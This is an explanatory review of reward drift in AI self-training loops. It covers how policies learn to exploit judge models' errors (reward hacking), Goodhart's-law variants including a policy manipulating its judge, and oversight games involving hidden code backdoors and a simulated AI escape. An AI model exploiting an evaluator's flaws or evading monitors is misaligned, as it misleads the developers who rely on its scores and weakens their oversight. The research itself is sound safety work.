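# How reward drift in self-training loops changes as policies and judges grow more capable

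## What a self-training loop is and how its reward can drift

A self-training loop trains a language model using scores from another model or a copy of itself. The model in training produces answers, the other model scores them, and a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the first model before the cycle repeats. Because the method needs few or no human labels, developers can use it on essays, summaries and research questions for which nobody has an answer key. Research on it has grown fast. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such loops, lists 318 papers on models evaluating models, 82 per cent of them from 2026.

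The weak point of a self-training loop is its evaluator. A score can rise because the answers improved or because they came to fit the evaluator's mistakes, and nothing inside the loop distinguishes the two cases. According to the survey, a loop can improve a model only to the extent that its evaluator is a good substitute for human judgment.

### One turn of the loop

The policy is the model in training, the one that writes the answers. The judge is the model that scores those answers and so supplies the reward, the number that training pushes up. One turn goes like this:

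1. The policy samples several answers to each question in a batch.
2. The judge reads each answer and gives it a score.
3. The update changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The changed policy samples again, and the judge scores the new answers.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a small loop of this sort on grade-school maths problems. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. The judge was given the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply Yes or No to whether the final answer was right. The more strongly the judge favoured Yes, the higher the reward. The update compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight. The loop ran for 150 to 250 steps.

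None of those steps checks whether an answer is correct. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the update makes the policy produce it more often, and it collects more reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that this happens only if the policy produces the error and the judge rewards it. A flaw in the judge therefore does no harm if the policy never produces an answer that triggers it.

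Judge hacking occurs when a policy learns to exploit a judge's errors to win reward. This doesn't require intent, because the training update reinforces whatever scored well. The resulting mistakes can look innocent. In one of Wang's runs, a policy added up the pictures that three children had drawn, got every intermediate step right, and then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The judge, a model nearly five times the policy's size, accepted the answer.

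Some judges are ordinary chat models that receive a question, an answer and a request for a verdict, as in Wang's loop. Others are reward models, which developers train on preference comparisons (pairs of answers, with a label for the better one) to output a number for any single answer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), give the standard formula that ties the numbers to the labels:

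P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R is the reward model's score. The predicted chance that one answer is better than another depends only on the difference between their scores, and a one-point lead gives a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts R until the predicted chances fit the labels. The model therefore learns to score answers like those in its comparisons, and often extrapolates badly to unfamiliar ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many reward models still fail to generalise reliably when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers changes.

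### How anyone can tell that the reward has drifted

To see whether quality rose, researchers need a reference measure, an independent check that the policy does not train on. It may be an answer key, a set of held-out tests, or a larger "gold" model that stands in for human raters. Reward drift is the widening gap during training between what the judge rewards and what the reference measure shows. Overoptimization is one form of drift, in which the reference measure rises and then falls while the judge's score keeps climbing. Drift can also happen without the early rise. In Wang's runs, the judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems never detectably improved.

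A gold model can also be wrong, which limits what can be proved with it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used one with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for short stories. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out story pairs, but people wrote those stories, and the figure may not hold for stories written by a heavily trained policy. Answer keys are much more reliable, though the software that extracts the final answer from the working also makes some mistakes.

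The number of training steps is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, because steps vary in size. Researchers often use the KL distance instead, which measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy gives high probability to answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written. It can also be used to limit this movement. Wolf and colleagues subtract a small multiple of it from the reward, so an unusual answer has to score well enough to offset the penalty. Wang and Lyu and colleagues trained without any such penalty, so their policies were less constrained to stay near the starting model.

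### Three kinds of loop

In the simplest kind of self-training loop, the judge is frozen, meaning it does not update while the policy trains. Apart from sampling noise, it gives the same answer the same score at the beginning and end of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning with AI feedback in place of human feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a smaller frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

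In a self-training loop, a judge's error rate can grow a great deal even if its weights stay fixed, because the answers it scores change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, describe something similar in chatbots already in use. They use the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge losing agreement with human raters because the cases it receives change. Those cases change for ordinary reasons, such as new habits among users, whereas every update in a training loop moves the answers towards whatever the judge overrates.

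The second kind replaces the judge each round. Kenton and colleagues think it natural that developers will use a model of the previous generation to judge the next one. The judge stays fixed within a round, and its standard changes abruptly between rounds. Wolf and colleagues studied a version in which the latest policy writes pairs of answers, a 7-billion-parameter gold model marks the better answer in each pair, a new reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the new reward model. Each new judge trains on the answers that fooled the last one, with labels from outside the loop, so it may learn to stop rewarding them. If the new judge is instead last round's policy, it gets no such outside correction, and its standard comes from training that an earlier judge scored.

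Other designs fall in between. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge adapts every round to the newest policy, with the stated aim of keeping the scoring suitable for that policy. In *VeriFine* (2026), a paper on reasoning for robots and other embodied systems, the policy and judge improve in turn over three rounds, and a fixed evaluator with reference answers checks the result. The policy gained 18.2 per cent over its starting score according to the fixed evaluator, and 22.2 per cent according to the loop's own final judge. The four-point gap may only reflect a difference in scale, but it could not have been measured without the fixed evaluator.

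In the third kind, a model judges its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential version. The model writes four answers to a new prompt, scores each out of five three times, and averages the scores. The best and worst answers form a pair, and training shifts the model towards the better one. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, because the quality of a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn. But the same weights now do both jobs, so an update meant to improve the answers also changes the scoring, and could make it laxer as easily as more accurate.

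When the judge is frozen, a rising score means that the answers either got better or got better at exploiting the judge. If the judge changes too, the score may also rise because the judge's standard has slipped, and scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop can accept a series of updates, each of which raises the measured score, while the true score falls.

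### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. The judge accepts 36 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. After some training, the policy still gets 40 right, and the judge still accepts 36 of those but now accepts 54 of the wrong ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
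| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Pass rate (all answers accepted) | 54% | 90% |
| Accuracy (answers that are right) | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate (wrong answers accepted) | 30% | 90% |
| Pass rate minus accuracy | 14 points | 50 points |

The pass rate rises by 36 points, but the policy has learned no mathematics. The entire rise comes from an increase in the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts.

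Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for the last row:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, here 4 of 40, or 10 per cent. The gap is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14 before training and 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.50 afterwards. Since a false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, here 60 points. If the policy got 95 of the 100 answers right, the gap could be at most 5 points, even if the judge accepted every wrong answer. Harder questions would raise that limit again, because the policy would get more of them wrong.

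A judge's verdicts can also become less informative about which answers are right. In the invented example, 36 of the 54 answers accepted before training were right, or two in three. After training, 36 of 90 were right, the same 40 per cent that picking answers at random would give. Researchers often measure this with AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented judge's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.50. This can happen even if the judge is frozen, because AUC depends on the answers being judged as well as on the judge. An AUC measured before training describes how the judge performs on answers that the policy may soon stop writing.

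The table gives two snapshots but not the timing of the change. Onset is how early in training the judge is fooled, and depth is the share of wrong answers it ends up accepting. Wang corrects for the errors a judge made from the start by dividing the rise in its false-positive rate by the largest rise possible, which here gives (0.90 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.86. He measures onset as the point at which this fraction passes a threshold, 0.3 or 0.5, and stays above it for two consecutive measurements. Onset and depth matter separately because a late onset leaves time to stop the run even if the eventual depth is large.

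In a self-judging loop, the same table could arise with no change in the answers if the judge had become laxer and passed 54 of the same 60. Telling the two cases apart requires scoring new answers with the old judge. Zhou does this and finds that the starting judge accepts the later policy's wrong answers far more often than the earlier policy's, so the answers in that loop had changed.

### What "more capable" can mean

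Models keep growing, and three questions follow for loops of this kind:

- What happens to reward drift when only the judge becomes more capable?
- What happens when only the policy does?
- What happens when both do, as when each generation of models trains under the one before?

The capability gap is how much more capable the judge is than the policy, and it is negative when the judge is weaker. If both improve equally, the gap stays the same. Drift should then stay the same if it depends only on the gap, but fall if it depends on the judge's own quality.

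Any answer also depends on what "more capable" means. It may mean more parameters, higher accuracy on a fixed test of judging, reasoning before the verdict, or skill at the task being judged. These often go together. Liu and colleagues find that a model's skill as a judge closely tracks its own reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and code, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges without a reference answer struggled to grade questions they could not answer themselves.

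A judge's size and its accuracy on a fixed test don't always indicate how easily a policy can exploit it. Wang's judges were similar in size but came from different model families, and how badly the policy fooled them varied widely. Test accuracy is an average over the answers in that test, but a policy needs only one kind of error that it can produce and the judge accepts. When Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, their policies exploited the more accurate one more often.

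A judge's reasoning can vary while its parameters stay the same. Kenton and colleagues weakened their standard judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. But reasoning doesn't always make a judge better for training. Raychev and colleagues built reasoning judges that were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict, yet the verdict-only judges usually trained the policy that the gold model preferred. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Skill at the task helps only if the judge uses it. Zhou's judge passed wrong answers when it simply read them, but rejected nearly all of them when it first had to commit to its own answer.

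One of Wang's pairings shows most of these disagreements. The judge had 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy, so by size it was the weaker model. The two were nearly tied on the held-out problems, with the judge solving 58.5 per cent and the policy 61 per cent. Wang's definition of the gap compares the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds, and by that measure the judge was stronger, with a gap of about +0.4.

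## What theory predicts when policies and judges grow

Explanations of why a judge's score diverges from real quality make different predictions about what happens as models grow. They differ mainly in the cause they propose, which may be the judge's errors, the number of wrong answers the policy still produces, or the difference in ability between the policy and the judge.

### Goodhart's law and its types

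The oldest explanation of reward drift is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In a self-training loop, the regularity is that answers a judge scores highly are usually better. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that can break such a link, and expect them to matter more as more optimization goes into the measure.

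Regressional Goodhart needs only random error. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus some noise. The highest-scoring answers will then be partly good and partly lucky, so their real quality is lower on average than their scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with score s:

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

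X is the true quality, Z is the judge's error, E is an average and Var is a variance, which measures spread. The formula is exact if quality and error are independent and both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It holds approximately if quality is normal and the error stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the slope from ordinary linear regression. The score's total variance is Var(X) + Var(Z), and only Var(X) comes from quality.

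Suppose quality and judge error both average zero, and quality has a variance of 1. If the judge's error also has a variance of 1, the fraction of score variance that comes from quality is one half, and an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the error variance is 0.25, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the expected quality to 2.4. A larger judge should therefore reduce this kind of drift, provided its errors are smaller. The policy affects the formula only through Var(X), the variance in quality among its answers. If a more capable policy answers everything about equally well, Var(X) is small and selection depends more on the judge's errors.

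Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes it as the easiest type to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can discount the scores to match. This discount helps less in a training loop. If the errors are equally large for every answer, it shrinks all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the policy would still train towards the same answers, although developers would have a more realistic estimate of the improvement.

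Under the formula, expected quality always rises with the score, but more slowly. Regressional Goodhart can therefore explain a widening gap between the two, but not overoptimization, where quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, and concluded that either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or another mechanism was at work.

The strength of the Goodhart effect depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model of a measure as goal plus error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough to make the effect strong, and among the top-scoring cases a higher score goes with a lower true value. A larger judge could be right more often on average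 and still make a few enormous errors. Making the judge larger helps with the strong effect only if it also removes those errors, and average accuracy would hardly show whether it had.

The other possible cause of a fall is extremal Goodhart, where the judge has learned a rule that works on ordinary answers and training pushes the policy towards answers where it doesn't. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better, which goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The rule may have been too simple from the start, or the relationship it captured may change at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* considers this type harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

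Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall they saw to extremal Goodhart, and the coefficient they associate with it shrank smoothly as their reward models grew. They take this as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. If they are right, a larger judge should reduce extremal drift as well as regressional drift.

The effect of a larger policy is less clear. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) compared policies of two sizes and found that they overoptimized by similar amounts, although one might expect the larger policy to find the judge's weak regions sooner. One possible explanation in the paper treats reward training as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy may then be a better prior, which models human-written answers more accurately without pushing harder against the judge. This is a hypothesis about 2022 models, based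 on only two policy sizes.

Causal Goodhart occurs when training changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers may be both long and good, but padding an answer only makes it longer. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their simple model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. Reward training tries to change a policy's goal in roughly the same way. Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the judge. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned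 that their results might not hold once models could.

So this is the type that a more capable policy should cause, perhaps quite suddenly. A larger judge may be harder to manipulate, but neither paper gives a formula for how much harder. A rising false-positive rate is not enough to show that this type has begun, since judge hacking can come from the training update alone.

### The judge account

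In both the regressional and extremal types, drift comes from flaws in the judge. Wang calls the view that the judge determines how fast and how far judge hacking goes the "judge account". On this view, a better judge reduces drift, whatever policy it is scoring.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) provides some mathematics for this view, in the case where the judge simply accepts or rejects. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is Youden's index, a standard measure of how good a test is:

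J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. On average, this gives a right answer an advantage of J divided by the standard deviation. Since a standard deviation can't be negative, the policy moves towards right answers when J is positive and towards wrong ones when J is negative. The policy's accuracy affects the standard deviation, and therefore the pace of learning, but not its direction.

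Training changes the two error rates, but this reasoning treats them as fixed and assumes the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In the earlier example of 100 questions, J falls from 0.6 to zero, and the reward no longer favours right answers. The starting value of J is reassuring only if the judge's errors have no pattern for a policy to learn.

When a judge wrongly accepts a pattern, it also matters how often the policy produces that pattern. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces it multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, 2 per cent of them contain the pattern and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the policy receives about three undeserved rewards per step. They hypothesize that exploitation sets in after a roughly fixed number of such rewards, so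 doubling the exposure should halve the time to onset. Two policies could therefore learn to exploit different flaws in the same judge. Greater capability would help if it made a policy less prone to the errors its judge accepts, and hurt if it let the policy produce errors that a weaker model could not.

### The headroom account

According to the headroom account, a policy's remaining room for error limits reward drift, because a policy that makes no mistakes leaves none for the judge to miss.

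Zhou's formula for the judge-truth gap (the pass rate minus accuracy) follows from counting the answers a judge accepts. Accepted right answers make up accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) of all answers, and accepted wrong answers make up (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate. Subtracting accuracy from their sum gives (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate, which cannot exceed 1 − accuracy.

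To see the effect of capability, keep a bad judge exactly as it is, with a false-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-negative rate of 0.05, and change only the policy:

| Policy's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.425 | 0.5 |
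| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.1 |

The gap falls from 71 points to 4.5 even though the judge is equally easy to fool in every row. Above an accuracy of about 95 per cent the gap would turn negative, because the judge would wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepted. A more capable policy might make subtler mistakes that the judge accepts more often, but at 90 per cent accuracy this could raise the gap to at most 10 points.

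All of this assumes that the tasks stay the same. If a policy that gets 90 per cent right moves on to problems where it gets 20 per cent right, it returns to the top row of the table. Developers have good reason to move it to harder problems, because the policy learns nothing from a question on which the judge accepts every answer.

Each undeserved reward also has more effect on hard questions. According to Lyu and colleagues, when the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer receives a push of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). The push is about 2.5 if the judge accepts one answer and about 0.5 if it accepts six. On a hard question, a bogus answer may well be the only accepted one in its group, and Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Low accuracy therefore raises the limit on drift and may also make drift approach that limit faster.

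How hard a task is depends on the policy. Zhou reports that a 4-billion-parameter model solved 64 per cent of problems from the upper difficulty levels of a maths benchmark when it could reason at length. Its gap before training was only 9 points. He concludes that a benchmark's difficulty doesn't predict the gap by itself, and that the policy's error rate on the task matters more.

The ceiling on drift can also move during a run. Zhou calculates it from the starting accuracy because accuracy barely changed in his loops. But in one of Wang's pairings, training on a weak judge's rewards cut a policy's accuracy on held-out problems from 33 per cent to 2 per cent, which would raise the ceiling from 67 points to 98. The ceiling also applies only when answers are either right or wrong. Essays have no accuracy in this sense, and a reward model's score has no fixed maximum, so the headroom account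 gives no numerical limit on drift in open-ended writing.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou's judge rejected nearly all wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched exactly.

Suppose the policy's answer is wrong. The judge can accept it only by having produced the same wrong answer, and to do that the judge must itself have made a mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

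false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on those problems

Under the independence bound, a judge that solves problems without being influenced by the policy's answers should accept wrong answers no more often than it gets problems wrong itself. Zhou's main judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so its ceiling was 7 per cent. The true rate should usually be lower, because two models that both go wrong won't always make the same mistake. Any judge above its ceiling must have let the policy's answer influence its own. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution but didn't make it commit to an answer first, it accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. He calculated that at least 1.2 bits of information about the policy's answer had leaked into the judge's supposedly independent solution.

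The bound uses the judge's accuracy only on the problems that the policy got wrong, which are likely to be harder than average. If the policy and judge learned from similar data, they may also fail on the same problems. A judge with an overall accuracy of 93 per cent could therefore do much worse on this subset, which would raise its ceiling.

The bound offers almost no protection on tasks that the judge can't solve. For a judge with an accuracy of 10 per cent, the bound is 90 per cent. Such a judge would also reject nearly all right answers, since it accepts only those it can reproduce, so the policy would get little reward for becoming more capable than the judge.

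Zhou tested this on programming problems without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge picked the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked the pick. The gap is the share of picks the judge passed minus the share that passed the hidden tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64. A 14-billion-parameter judge that committed first did no better than the 8-billion one, so the benefit levelled off with gaps still above 0.2.

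Having the judge commit to an answer first therefore helps on problems the judge can already solve. A self-training loop at the frontier may have few of these, because the problems that leave the policy the most room for error are also the ones its judge is least likely to solve. The procedure also needs final answers that can be compared for an exact match, and Zhou leaves extending it to open-ended work for later research.

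### Why a panel of judges shares its members' mistakes

Another remedy is to use several judges and reward an answer only if all of them accept it. If three judges each independently accepted half of all wrong answers, the panel would accept only one in eight. Zhou argues that the judges won't be independent, because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

Suppose half of the policy's wrong answers look plausible and half don't. Each judge accepts 90 per cent of the plausible ones and 10 per cent of the others, so each has a false-positive rate of 50 per cent. The panel accepts 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the plausible ones and almost none of the others. Overall it accepts about 36 per cent of wrong answers, nearly three times the 12.5 per cent expected if the judges' errors were independent. If training then makes all of the policy's mistakes plausible, the panel accepts 73 per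 cent of them.

Zhou proves the general version with a standard inequality. If every judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with the same plausibility signal, the panel's false-positive rate is at least the product of its members' rates. The problem also affects majority votes and any other rule in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, because the panel is nearly certain to accept whenever all its judges are.

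The effect is smaller in Zhou's data than in the invented example. After training, three judges from different model families all accepted 55 per cent of one policy's wrong answers, compared with the 47 per cent expected from independent judges. Most of the panel's weakness came from its members' high individual rates of accepting wrong answers, two of which were above 90 per cent. Still, the panel did hardly better than its strictest member, which accepted 57 per cent.

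This argument assumes that the judges all respond to the same signal, plausibility. A judge that runs the code or solves the problem itself responds to something else, so it can reject answers that the others all accept. Adding larger judges of the same kind would help only if their size changed what they respond to.

### The gap account

The gap account attributes drift to the difference in capability between judge and policy. Wang traces this account to two sources. Kenton and colleagues hold that judge hacking worsens when the judge is the weaker model, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of oversight.

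Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model receives an Elo rating for each role, as chess players do, and the ratings give the Guard's chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 per cent of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent. These ratings apply to one particular game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues use each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. They propose that a model's game rating stays at a floor until the model has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

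All three stretches appeared in a toy counting game. In four games closer to real oversight, the slopes for Guard and Houdini differed considerably:

- In Mafia, a game in which players try to identify a hidden killer, both ratings rose with general ability, and the Guard's rose faster.
- In a debate in front of a judge, the judge's rating rose and the debaters' stayed flat on most of the question sets.
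- In a game about hiding a backdoor in code, the Houdini's rating rose steeply and the Guard's hardly moved.
- In a simulated escape from an AI company, the Guard's rating rose and the Houdini's stayed roughly constant.

These slopes determine what happens when judge and policy improve together. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the judge's lead in the game changes by 100 times the difference between the two slopes. If the slopes are equal, the lead stays the same, and only the gap in general ability matters. If the judge's rating rises by 0.5 points per general point and the policy's by 1, a judge that starts level loses 50 points per 100-point generation. After four generations its chance of winning has fallen from 50 per cent to 24 per cent, although the gap in general ability never changed. With the slopes swapped, its chance would rise to 76 per cent. A judge whose rating has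 levelled off gains nothing from further growth, while the policy may still be improving.

The backdoor game looks the most worrying for loops at larger scale, but its steep slope for the policy may reflect general competence at the task rather than special skill at fooling a judge. More capable Houdinis succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models escaped detection no more often.

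Engels and colleagues also consider chains of oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. This resembles a loop in which each generation of models trains under the one before. The overseer has to win at every link, so the probabilities multiply. For a total gap of 400 points of general ability, with the best number of links, they estimate success rates of 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for backdoors and 9.4 per cent for the escape game. The debate figure is close to the 50 per cent that a judge would get by guessing at random.

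None of these games involved training a model. Prompts told the Houdinis to misbehave, and each game began afresh. A self-training loop updates the policy after every success, so the Guard's failure rate corresponds roughly to a judge's false-positive rate before training starts. The theoretical model does not cover how far training then raises that rate. The account plausibly extends to reward drift, but the games did not test this.

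The gap account and the judge account are also hard to tell apart. Giving the same policy a better judge widens the gap in the judge's favour, so both accounts predict less drift. As Wang points out, separating them takes a crossed design, with pairings that have similar gaps but different judges.

### Predictions for the three kinds of growth

| Account | Only the judge grows | Only the policy grows | Both grow | Main assumption |
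|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional Goodhart | Drift shrinks | Little change, unless the policy's answers become more alike in quality | Drift shrinks | The judge's errors are random and rarely huge |
| Extremal Goodhart | Drift shrinks | Unclear; drift grows if the policy reaches stranger answers | Depends on whether the judge's reliable range keeps up | A larger judge has learned rules that hold more widely |
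| Adversarial Goodhart | May shrink | Drift grows, perhaps suddenly | Unclear; earlier trends may break | The policy becomes able to manipulate the judge |
| Judge account | Drift shrinks | No change | Drift shrinks | The judge's quality matters whatever the policy |
| Headroom account | Drift shrinks if the judge accepts fewer wrong answers, but its ceiling stays put | Drift shrinks on the same tasks and can return on harder ones | The same, with the better judge as a further help | Answers are either right or wrong |
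| Independence bound, for judges that answer first | Ceiling falls as the judge solves more | No change, unless the policy's remaining errors fall on problems the judge also fails | Ceiling stays low only while the judge can solve the tasks | The judge commits to its own answer, and answers can match exactly |
| Gap account | Drift shrinks | Drift grows | No change if the two rating slopes are equal; otherwise the steeper slope wins | Results from prompted games carry over to training |

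## Experiments with learned reward models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI first measured the effect of judge size. They used learned reward models, which come in many sizes and can all train on the same labels. They wanted to predict how far a developer can push a policy towards high scores before its answers get worse, and how that limit changes as the models grow. Later researchers have reused their design, their formulas or both.

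### A large reward model in place of people

Human raters would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold model, with 6 billion parameters. The experiment went like this:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which stayed out of training as a test set.
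3. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the other 90,000. These were the judges.
4. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, optimized its answers for one judge's score, while the gold model scored the same answers without influencing them.

The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the judge selects the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, and the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. It is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL distance when the logarithm is natural) for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000. The other method is reinforcement learning, as in a self-training loop.

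A riddle in the paper's appendix, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water, shows what can go wrong. From 10 answers, a judge with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The judge's own score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. But from 30,000 answers, the judge picked one about potholes, which the gold model rated at 0.55, slightly above the sponge, so the gold model's ratings can also be odd.

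### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions show overoptimization as a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R starts at zero, the average for the untrained policy. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data. α governs the early improvement, and β governs the penalty that builds up with distance. They chose the formulas by trying several forms and keeping the ones that worked best, rather than deriving them from a theory of why judges fail. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold right at the start of training, where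 its slope is infinite.

The peak is the point where the slope reaches zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and therefore

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this into the formula gives a gold score of β × d at the peak. The table compares two hypothetical judges that share α = 1 and differ only in β.

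| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.72 | 4.48 |
| KL distance at the peak | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| KL distance at which the gold score is back to zero | 55 | 148 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the best achievable quality by about a third and lets the policy move 2.7 times as far in KL distance before quality starts to fall.

These distances depend on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to the safe distance for the other. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising KL distance during reinforcement learning. The penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, though they warn that this result could depend on their settings.

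### What a larger judge changes

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. On that trend, going from 30 million to 300 million parameters reduces β by about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the judge's size, and a single value fitted all the judges.

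If α is the same for every judge, judge size matters only later in training. At d = 1, log d is zero, so the formula gives a gold score of α for every judge. Beyond that point, policies trained by smaller judges fall behind, peak sooner and then get worse. A short training run could therefore make a small judge look as good as a large one.

This is good evidence for the judge account. Wolf and colleagues found the same trend with much smaller models, where judges with 160 million parameters consistently trained better policies than judges with 70 million. But the larger judges in Gao's experiments are also closer in size to the gold model, and the judges and gold model all come from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Some of the improvement may come from large judges sharing the gold model's mistakes, which human raters would not share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models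 could make their results differ from results with human raters. They also point out that their experiment leaves out another source of drift, which is that human labels don't always match what people want.

### Larger policies under the same judge

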